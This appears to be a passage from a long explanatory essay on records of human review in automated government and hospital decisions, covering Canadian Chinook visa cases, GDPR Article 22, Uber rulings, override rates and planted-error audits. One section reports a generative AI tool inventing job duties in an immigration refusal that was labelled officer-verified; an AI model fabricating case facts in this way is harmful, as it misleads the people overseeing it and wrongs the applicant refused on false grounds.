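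Agencies may have guidelines, and officers may follow them most of the time. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a company wanted government grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, but officials had a policy against grants for items under £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy, provided that officials would listen to anyone with something new to say. In a good record, the officer therefore names the guideline and explains why this case does or does not fit it. The sentence "I have considered whether to depart from the guidance" shows very little, because an officer can paste it into every file.

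Two of the American decisions above involved something close to fettering. In *Chenery*, the Commission thought that court precedents controlled its decision, although Congress had left it free to develop its own view of what was "fair and equitable". In the DACA case, the Attorney General's conclusion that the program was unlawful bound Duke, but the legal reasoning behind it concerned work permits and other benefits. Duke could have ended the benefits and still protected people from deportation, an option her memorandum never discussed. In both cases a court could see the mistake because the agency had written down its reasoning.

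### Ilyas v Canada

An agency can lose in court even when its record identifies the decision-maker, as happened in the Federal Court case *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025). Imran Ilyas, who ran an educational institution in Pakistan, applied for a visa to visit Canada and explore setting up a business there. An officer of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused his application on 3 March 2024.

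The officer's notes were four sentences long. One described Ilyas's business purpose as "insufficiently substantiated". The other three recorded that the officer had reviewed the application, was not satisfied that Ilyas would leave Canada on time, and had refused it "for the reasons above".

Ilyas argued that Chinook, a tool the department uses to process visa files, had probably made the decision with no human involved. He based this on three entries in the case system from the day of the decision, which all had the same time, 4:47:48 pm, and on his belief that the system did not identify any officer. Justice Darren Thorne disagreed, because the system listed the officer's identification number and Ilyas had no evidence that software alone had decided.

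The identical timestamps would not have proved much, because they may only show when the system saved the entries. An officer who studied the file for an hour and then saved everything with one click could leave the same three timestamps as an officer who clicked without reading.

But Ilyas won, because the officer did not explain in the notes why the evidence for his business purpose was insufficient. He had submitted a letter about his management of the institution in Pakistan, along with financial documents. The officer was free to find these unconvincing but had to give some explanation. The government's lawyers suggested that the reason was the lack of an itinerary or similar document to support Ilyas's plans to visit schools, meet agents and research the market. Thorne agreed that this might have been a valid reason "had the Officer actually said this". He cited *Vavilov* in refusing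 to guess at the officer's reason, and sent the application to a different officer.

The person field and the reasons field need separate checks. IRCC could not make up for empty reasons by citing the officer's number, and good reasons for the late claim could not make up for officer 4417's expired delegation.

Reasons can be brief and still hold up in court. In the Federal Court case *Pjetracaj v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), an Albanian man challenged a refusal to let him visit his son, arguing in part that Chinook had made the decision. The officer's short notes mentioned a US$10,000 deposit made the day before the bank statement, a second account with no transaction history, and a one-year work contract. The court rejected the complaint that this was generic language and upheld the refusal. The notes were specific enough for Pal Pjetracaj to know that the deposit was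 a problem, though he might disagree with the officer about it.

### Chinook and its deleted notes

IRCC developed Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, in 2018 to cope with a growing number of visa applications. It arranges information from the case system into columns such as age and marital status. It also offers officers pre-written reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant. IRCC says that Chinook does not recommend decisions or use artificial intelligence to make them, according to Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

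Applicants have tried to overturn immigration refusals because officers used software. In *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), a Federal Court case, an Iranian man who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada argued that his work permit refusal was based on artificial intelligence. Justice Henry Brown accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but the evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that the question was whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

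Majid Haghshenas also complained that IRCC had not sent the officer's notes with the refusal letter. Brown replied that applicants who want the working file must ask for it. According to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*, IRCC has included the officer's decision note with most refusals of temporary residence since July 2025, and of permanent residence since May 2026, though it may remove sensitive parts. IRCC tells people who go to court to state that they have not received reasons, even if they have the note, so that the court can request the complete version.

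In *Mehrara*, the applicant tried more directly to find out what Chinook had contributed. Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian who had run a production workshop, wanted to study management in Canada. An officer refused her application, partly because the studies did not seem a logical step in her career, and noted that Chinook had assisted with the file. Mehrara argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, and that the court needed the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the spreadsheet itself from the tool. The department deletes this material every day.

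Justice Michael Battista called the fettering argument speculative. It rested on training manuals that the officer had not produced, an affidavit that resembled another officer's, and the applicants' own estimate of how long the officer had spent on the file. He did not think the court needed the deleted material either:

- Working notes are temporary reminders, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note". The officer's final reasons replace them, and a court reviews those. Battista also thought that reviewing officials' passing thoughts would make the courts' job unworkable.
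- Risk indicators are warnings based on patterns in earlier applications. The case system recorded "N/A" for Mehrara, so there was nothing to disclose.
- The spreadsheet organised information that the case system already held, apart from the working notes.

Mehrara won without any of it because she had explained in detail how the course would help her run a workshop, and the officer had not said why that explanation was unconvincing. The court could see this omission by comparing her application with the officer's reasons.

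The treatment of working notes in *Mehrara* looks very different from that in *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case in the previous section, where an officer's internal notes outweighed the letter he had sent. The courts were answering different questions. The Australian judges had to determine whether the officer had reached a decision at all, which nobody disputed in *Mehrara*, where the issue was whether the stated reasons supported the decision. An agency cannot know in advance which question someone will raise, which is a good argument for keeping the notes.

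Battista himself warned that the deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record might be incomplete in another case, particularly one with risk indicators. An earlier court had left the issue open in *Ocran* (2022), where the spreadsheets were also gone, according to the immigration lawyers' group CILA.

According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such tools. The post reads *Mehrara* as requiring the government to disclose more only if the reasons themselves suggest that a tool improperly affected the decision. It connects this to the general secrecy of officials' deliberations, and suggests that critics try access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

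An officer might see a shortened version of an application on screen, miss an important document, and then write reasons that look complete. In *Khosravi* (2023), a case Karas and Asadi describe, the judge warned that a decision based on a truncated view of the file may be unreasonable. The problem was visible there because the reasons failed to address the applicant's study plan. When it is not visible, the best evidence would be a copy of what the officer saw, but IRCC deletes that copy by the next day. Keeping it for as long as someone can challenge the refusal would be a modest change.

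### Explaining a decision that software made

When software makes a decision alone, there is no officer to ask for reasons. EU data protection law instead gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's top court explained what this means in a 2025 ruling on a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

A phone company turned down a customer in Austria, known in the case as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the firm replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The assessment the phone company relied on had apparently shown the opposite. An expert for the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, the value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before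 and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, including why the real result differed from the one she had received. Sending her an algorithm or a description of every step would not be enough, because she would not be able to understand it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), highlights the more useful approach of telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

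The words "actually applied" matter most in this ruling, because a clear explanation of some other calculation would mislead the customer. CK had no way to test the explanation she got. Only someone with access to the real inputs and the version of the system that ran can confirm that an explanation is true, so the firm has to keep both, even if the customer never sees them.

The ruling concerned decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would not have applied to a visa officer who used software for help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that people make using the output of high-risk AI systems. Radtke's *Right to explanation* examines how much the new right adds to the existing one.

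### Reasons that software drafts

Pre-written sentences are common in large agencies, and Canadian judges do not object to them in principle. Karas and Asadi cite *Safarian* (2023), in which the judge accepted that standard language is not automatically improper but set aside the refusal because its reasons were illogical. A standard sentence such as "you did not provide bank statements" is fine if it is true.

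Generative AI creates a different problem because it can write reasons that sound specific to the case but are false. Kémy Adé, a McMaster University researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, applied for permanent residence in Canada. IRCC refused her application in February 2026, saying her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed (Powell, 2026). The refusal listed her duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and troubleshooting. Adé had never done this work or mentioned it in her application, according to The Gleaner (2026), which relied on reporting by the Toronto Star.

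According to a summary on the technology site Slashdot, *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* (haroldbasset, 2026), the Star believed this was the first refusal in which the immigration department explicitly mentioned using generative AI to support processing. The refusal letter reportedly also carried a disclaimer that an officer had verified all the generated content. If so, the officer either did not check the job duties against the application or checked them very poorly.

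The department's stated policy is not much help here. IRCC's briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* says that staff may not use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications, but it also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses of AI. An officer who relies on such a summary to decide an application seems to be using generative AI to support the decision.

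Adé could easily refute her refusal by comparing it with her application and showing that the letter misdescribed her duties. If the officer had written that her experience was "insufficiently substantiated", as in *Ilyas*, the same mistake could have stayed hidden. This is an argument for requiring machine-drafted reasons to state specific facts, even though software sometimes invents them.

The record should keep the software's draft, the software version and the officer's final text, so that a reader can see what the officer changed. Each fact in the draft should link to the page of the application that supports it. No page supported the claim that Adé worked on robot panels, so that claim could not have been linked.

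The system should ask the officer for the main reason and record it before generating any text. Suppose an officer clicks "refuse" and the software then composes an explanation from the file. The explanation appears within a second and carries the same date as the decision, but it may have nothing to do with why the officer clicked. It is still a later justification of the kind that worried the American judges.

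### Two reasons for the late claim

Officer 4417 could have accepted the late claim with a note like the one in *Ilyas*:

> I have reviewed the claim and the evidence. Weighing all the factors, I am satisfied that there is good cause. Late claim accepted.

Or the officer could have written this, assuming that the agency had the invented guidance about phones:

> The discharge letter shows a hospital stay from 27 February to 7 April, with two operations. The claimant could probably have filed by phone in the last week, and our guidance suggests refusing in that case. I have not followed it, because a reasonable patient recovering from two operations might well not have filed from the ward. The call log shows the claimant rang us on 8 April, the day after going home. Filing on 11 April was prompt. I find good cause for the whole delay. I would have refused if the claimant had waited several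 weeks after discharge without contacting us.

| What a reviewer could test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the officer have the facts right? | There are no facts to check | Compare the dates with the discharge letter and call log |
| Did the officer apply the legal test? | It mentions good cause but not how long it lasted | It covers the whole delay, including the days at home |
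| Did the officer deal with contrary evidence? | Impossible to tell | Yes, the phone on the ward |
| Did the officer treat the guidance as binding? | Impossible to tell | No, and it explains the departure |
| Would a similar claim get the same answer? | There is nothing to compare | Compare the length of stay, the treatment and what the claimant did after discharge |

A quick way to spot the first kind is to imagine it in someone else's file. It would fit a claimant who had been on holiday just as well.

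The second version took perhaps five minutes longer to write. Reasons are useful even for an acceptance, though the officer may wonder who will read them, since Canada sends its decision notes with refusals and the American duty in the table applies to denials. An officer who accepts late claims from friends would also prefer the first version, and an auditor who suspects this has little evidence except the recorded reasons.

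## Telling real review from routine sign-off

In *Ilyas*, the officer's number established who had made the decision, but not whether that officer had read the file. Under data protection law in Europe and Britain, a number is not enough, because people have extra rights when nobody really took part in a decision about them.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

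The obvious way around the word "solely" is to put a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled out one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay. When OQ asked what data the agency held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

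The court held that calculating a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, took the view that only the bank made a decision. That would have made Article 22 easy to get around, because SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation and the bank could not give one, since it did not know how the score worked.

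The judgment relies on how closely refusals followed low scores and does not examine what any bank employee did with a file. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it depends on the German court's description of how closely the two were linked. It sets no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Even if a bank followed a score almost every time because the score was nearly always right, the score would still count as a decision.

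### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards much like the old ones. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

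Under the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The text does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations that settle whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

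The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to fill the gap. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
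- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Every decision needs real human review. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks remain fully automated. Designing the system does not count as review either. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

An organisation can prove once for each member of staff that they have authority, with a delegation, and training, with a certificate. It is much harder to prove that officer 4417 took the discharge letter into account on 16 April.

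Organisations have a reason to exaggerate the human role, since a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside these safeguards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that other duties may still apply. The American privacy group EPIC complains in its *Comments on UK ICO draft guidance on automated decision-making* that the guidance addresses too narrow a class of decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO put the guidance out for consultation in March 2026, and in *AI and recruitment* the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later that year.

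### What the Amsterdam court looked for

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said that two employees on its risk team had to agree before it closed a flagged account. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* case summary. EU Law Analysis (2021) attributes the result partly to Dutch civil procedure, because the drivers had not contested Uber's account of what the team did.

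The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely and ruled for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives the fullest account. Uber's internal protocols required the risk team to analyse facts beyond the software's signal. But Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced these three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. Uber therefore had not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

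The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed it.

An interview is good evidence of review because a second person can confirm that it happened and the answers could change the result. It cannot be the only acceptable evidence, because an employee could spend an hour comparing a driver's routes with the fares and never need to interview anyone. The record should then show which trips the employee looked at and what they found. A protocol is much weaker evidence, since it describes only what employees were supposed to do.

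Three years later the same issue cost Uber far more. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million over a "complete absence of human intervention" in some account deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from France's regulator, the CNIL. These included temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report. The two sides disagree about whether a person looked at those accounts before Uber closed them, which good records of individual reviews should be able to settle.

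### IPIC and the cost of saying no

The screen that staff work with largely determines what their records contain. The UK Home Office uses a rule system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends immigration cases and possible next actions. Staff accept or reject each recommendation.

In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a tool used in electronic monitoring. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* draws on training manuals that the Home Office released under freedom of information law. It says that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also says that caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

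Suppose a caseworker handles 40 recommendations a day and has to explain only the ones they reject, which takes three minutes each. Rejecting eight adds 24 minutes of work and gives a supervisor eight explanations to criticise, both of which the caseworker can avoid by accepting all 40. Because the file contains reasons only for rejections, a reader can't tell whether an acceptance was careful or careless.

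This design is defensible because departures usually need more explanation than routine decisions. The English courts applied the same principle to the Home Secretary in *Doody*. If staff had to explain every acceptance, they would soon paste in the same sentence each time. A better compromise would be to ask for a short reason in one case out of 20, chosen at random, before the "accept" and "reject" buttons appear, so that both answers take the same effort.

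The Home Office says that staff decide every case. In a freedom of information dispute described in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it said that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, that it encourages them to reject inappropriate ones, and that an accepted action happens only once someone enters it in the main casework system. It also said that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next, never whether to grant an application or bail.

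The ICO accepted this explanation when deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its manuals, and it was not investigating how caseworkers behave. Its view that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool also assumes that a person reviews the recommendations, which Privacy International disputes. And setting priorities can itself be a decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts patients by urgency, which counts as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved.

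Privacy International had reported no outcome by 30 May 2026. The most useful evidence would be the acceptance rate and the time staff spend on each recommendation, though both figures are easy to misread.

### Override rates and review times

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined the help they could get. A computer assigned each profile, and a job centre clerk could change it. Clerks changed about 0.6% of profiles, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). *Automating Society* (AlgorithmWatch, 2019) attributes this to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Those explanations are plausible, but the figure counts only recorded changes, so it would miss any clerk who adjusted a questionnaire answer to get a different profile before the computer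 calculated it. Nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong, either. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on other grounds.

Spanish police use software called VioGén to rate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers accept the rating about 95% of the time. Their override rate is therefore roughly eight times the Polish one. The software may be wrong more often, so the difference doesn't show that Spanish officers review eight times as carefully.

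Review times can be more revealing when they are extreme. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica published in 2023. An algorithm had flagged each claim as a mismatch between the diagnosis and the test or procedure. A former Cigna doctor described signing off on 50 at a time in about ten seconds.

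Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system matched codes, without artificial intelligence, to speed up payment for routine claims. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. This answers the charge that patients went untreated, though some were billed, but it does not explain what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds. That figure is an average, so a few reviews could have been much longer. There could not have been many, because spending five minutes on each of just 1,200 of the claims would have used up all 100 hours.

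Better evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff see a risk score when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score they saw was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. The study covers one office, and the staff had other information about the families, but the comparison shows that they were using judgment, which an override rate alone could not have shown.

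### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers who run experiments know which recommendations are wrong, because they chose them. The results are mixed.

Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Human review therefore gave little protection against discrimination, the kind of error that European lawmakers worry about most.

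In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. Some had to correct the suggestions they marked as wrong, so finding an error meant more work. That group engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. The task was low-stakes and the participants were not caseworkers, but the result supports Privacy International's complaint about IPIC, where rejecting a recommendation also takes more work than accepting it.

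Automation bias does not appear in every study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and did not find that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert giving the same advice. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used on childcare benefits, and the scandal had probably made them cautious.

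Requiring reviewers to justify themselves may help. In an experiment reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to make them review it carefully. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023), participants used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Those told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. This result weakens the case for the Commonwealth Ombudsman's suggestion that the screen should remind officers that the final decision is theirs. A note about the mistakes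 the system tends to make would probably work better.

The results of these experiments are fairly consistent if what matters is whether reviewers expect someone to check their accuracy. Requiring reviewers to write reasons that nobody reads would not create that expectation. However, neither the flight task nor the hiring task resembles a year of routine claims, and the effect of accountability could easily wear off.

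### Ten overrides each

Suppose a rule system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Reviewer A finds 20% of the errors and never rejects a correct decision, so A overrides 10 cases. Reviewer B also overrides 10 cases, by rejecting 1% of them at random without reading them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 10 of 50 | 0.5 of 50 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 0 | 9.5 |
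| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Final decisions that are right | 960 | 941 |
| Planted errors found, out of 100 | 20 | 1 |

Without a reviewer, 950 decisions would have been right. Reviewer B makes the results worse than that, despite having the same override rate as a colleague who improves them.

The override rate mixes two quantities. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects, then:

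override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

This is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.01 for Reviewer A and 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.01 for Reviewer B. Even an auditor who knows the system's error rate has one equation with two unknowns, so they can't distinguish the two reviewers by this figure alone.

A low override rate can still put an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers caught. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 0.6% of them caught at most 12% of the errors. If only 0.5% were wrong, the clerks could have caught every error. A low rate is therefore evidence of poor review only when there is separate evidence that the system makes many mistakes.

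The easiest next step is for a senior colleague to check the overrides. All ten of Reviewer A's would be right, but only about one in 20 of Reviewer B's. The check would quickly show that Reviewer B's overrides are unreliable, but it would also make Reviewer A look perfect, even though A missed 40 errors.

Planted cases measure how many errors a reviewer misses. The agency takes realistic files for which it already knows the right answer, attaches a wrong output to each and mixes them into the queue. Twenty are enough for a first impression. Reviewer A would find four on average and has only about a 1% chance of finding none, while Reviewer B has an 82% chance of finding none. With 100 planted errors, Reviewer B would have less than a 1% chance of finding five or more. The agency should also plant some cases with correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get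 a perfect score.

Airport security tests screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. So if planted errors are common, reviewers become more alert than usual, and the test overstates how many errors they normally catch. Planted cases also test only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. The agency has to withdraw each planted case before it triggers a payment or a letter, and label it in the audit trail afterwards so that nobody mistakes it for a real decision.

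### Other signals

Agencies that do not want to plant cases can look at what reviewers leave behind in the system.

| Signal | What it can show | How it misleads | Cost to staff privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | A review too short for anyone to have read the file | A long time may be a lunch break, and a short one an easy case | Moderate, and high if the agency tracks each minute |
| Documents opened | That the reviewer never saw a decisive document | Opening a file is not reading it | Low if the log covers only case files |
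| Agreement with a second reviewer | Whether two people reach the same view of the case | Both may be copying the system | Low, since it uses only their decisions |
| Planted errors | How many errors of a known kind the reviewer finds | Staff may learn to spot the planted cases | Moderate, because it tests staff without telling them when |

Logs of time spent and documents opened are much better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If officer 4417 had decided the late claim without opening the discharge letter, the log would be strong evidence that the officer had not reviewed the claim properly. Having the letter open for four minutes proves only that the officer could have read it. In the hiring experiment, though, people who checked more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants, so these logs are somewhat useful on average, even if they prove little about a single case.

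Agreement between reviewers is less convincing than it sounds. Two people like Reviewer B, working separately and rejecting 1% of cases at random, would agree on 98.0% of all cases. Two people like Reviewer A would agree on 98.4%, if each finds errors independently. When nearly every output is right, the cases that both reviewers rejected are more informative. Two Reviewer As would reject about two of the same cases per 1,000, while two Reviewer Bs would reject one of the same cases per 10,000.

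The second reviewer should also decide before seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's answer. Uber required two employees to agree, but if both started from the same fraud signal, their agreement may have reflected only that signal.

Staff have data protection rights too. The GDPR principles that the CJEU set out in the SCHUFA judgment, such as collecting only the data necessary for a purpose and keeping it no longer than necessary, apply to an officer's activity log as well as a loan applicant's file. Recording which case documents an officer opened is easy to justify, because an appellant may need to know. Filming the officer's screen all day is harder to justify and would also capture other claimants' data.

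An agency can get most of the benefit by testing its staff with planted cases a few times a year and reporting the results by team. It should tell staff that it does this. It should also avoid turning review times into targets, because an officer who knows that the agency times reviews can leave a file open without reading it.

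## Recording overrides in hospitals

Hospital staff commonly override computers when a doctor prescribes a drug despite a warning, or when someone opens a patient's record that the system would normally keep closed to them. In both cases the software usually asks for a reason. Researchers have checked samples of these reasons against patients' charts to see how often they were true.

### Overriding a drug warning

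Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin develops a urinary infection, and a doctor with staff number 2086 orders the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. The prescribing system checks the order against the patient's medication list and finds that the two drugs together can cause bleeding. It interrupts the doctor with a warning and suggests a blood-clotting test within a few days. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the warning. This doctor overrides it and picks "will monitor as recommended" from a list of reasons, and the order goes to the pharmacy. The system stores the warning, the reason, the doctor's staff number and the time.

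*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted what doctors entered in response to medication warnings at two hospitals in Riyadh. Between June 2015 and December 2017, the system produced 4.4 million warnings, and doctors overrode 95% of them. They had to choose a reason from a menu, but one option was to give no reason.

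| Entry | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 43.4% |
| No reason selected | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 3.0% |
| Free text | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 2.4% |

None of the menu options states a fact about the patient. The most common choice, "Physician approved override", adds almost nothing because the system had already recorded that someone overrode the warning. Requiring every doctor to choose a reason would hardly have improved the records.

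Doctors entered free text for only 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few of the others were useful, including one explaining that the patient had received all the prescriptions at once because they were struggling with refills that fell due on different days.

A doctor who gave a bad reason may still have made a good decision. Two pharmacists examined 307 of the overrides and agreed with 79% of them. Their sample included rare kinds of warning about as often as common ones, and weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each kind raises the figure to about 87%. But the pharmacists agreed with only 23 of 37 overrides of drug allergy warnings, and the reasons on the menu would not help a reader identify the other 14.

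The system also produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. A doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs. Doctors won't write a thoughtful reason for each one. Duplicate-drug warnings made up four-fifths of the total, so the hospitals would probably improve their records most by switching many of them off.

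Results from other hospitals vary widely. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Wong and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overrides in intensive care and found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

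### What doctors did after "will monitor"

Doctor 2086 gave a promise as the reason, and a hospital can check whether the doctor kept it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reports such a check at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already removed many pointless warnings. Their system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations outright and displayed minor warnings without interrupting the doctor. For combinations in between, doctors could override the warning by choosing a reason.

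The researchers took 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. They judged 158 of these overrides inappropriate, largely on the basis of the drug combination. That is 32%, slightly less than the "over one third" the article reports. The share would probably be lower for a typical prescriber. A pharmacist then checked the stated reasons against patients' charts.

| Reason given | What the pharmacist looked for | Found |
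|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | A test ordered in time, for example within three weeks for warfarin | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The recommended dose, or monitoring and any change it called for | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug for its level in the body to settle | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | A possible reason anywhere in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

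Doctors were more reliable about what had already happened than about what they were going to do, so a reader should treat "will monitor" as a plan and look for the test result before assuming the monitoring happened.

The last row shows that an empty reason field does not prove that the doctor had no reason. But a pharmacist who searches a chart for a justification will often find one, even if the doctor had none. In 47 of these cases, the justification was that the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. The doctor may have had that in mind or may simply have wanted to close the window. American courts reject reasons that agencies produce afterwards partly because of this problem.

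The system had offered doctors the option to order a blood test while overriding the warning, but most of those who promised monitoring did not order one in time. It would be better if the system ordered the test automatically when a doctor selected "will monitor", and alerted someone if no result arrived. The test would then go ahead unless the doctor cancelled it. Hospitals may not need a pharmacist to read every chart. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, examined whether the logs that hospitals already keep could show what primary care doctors did after opening an alert.

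### Overrides at the drug cabinet

Many hospital wards keep medicines in automated dispensing cabinets, which normally release a drug only against an order that a pharmacist has checked. An override, meant for emergencies, lets nurses take a drug without that check. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*. In one of them, a 2023 article, Aschenbrenner warns that nurses often use the override when there is no emergency, and that this contributes to medication errors.

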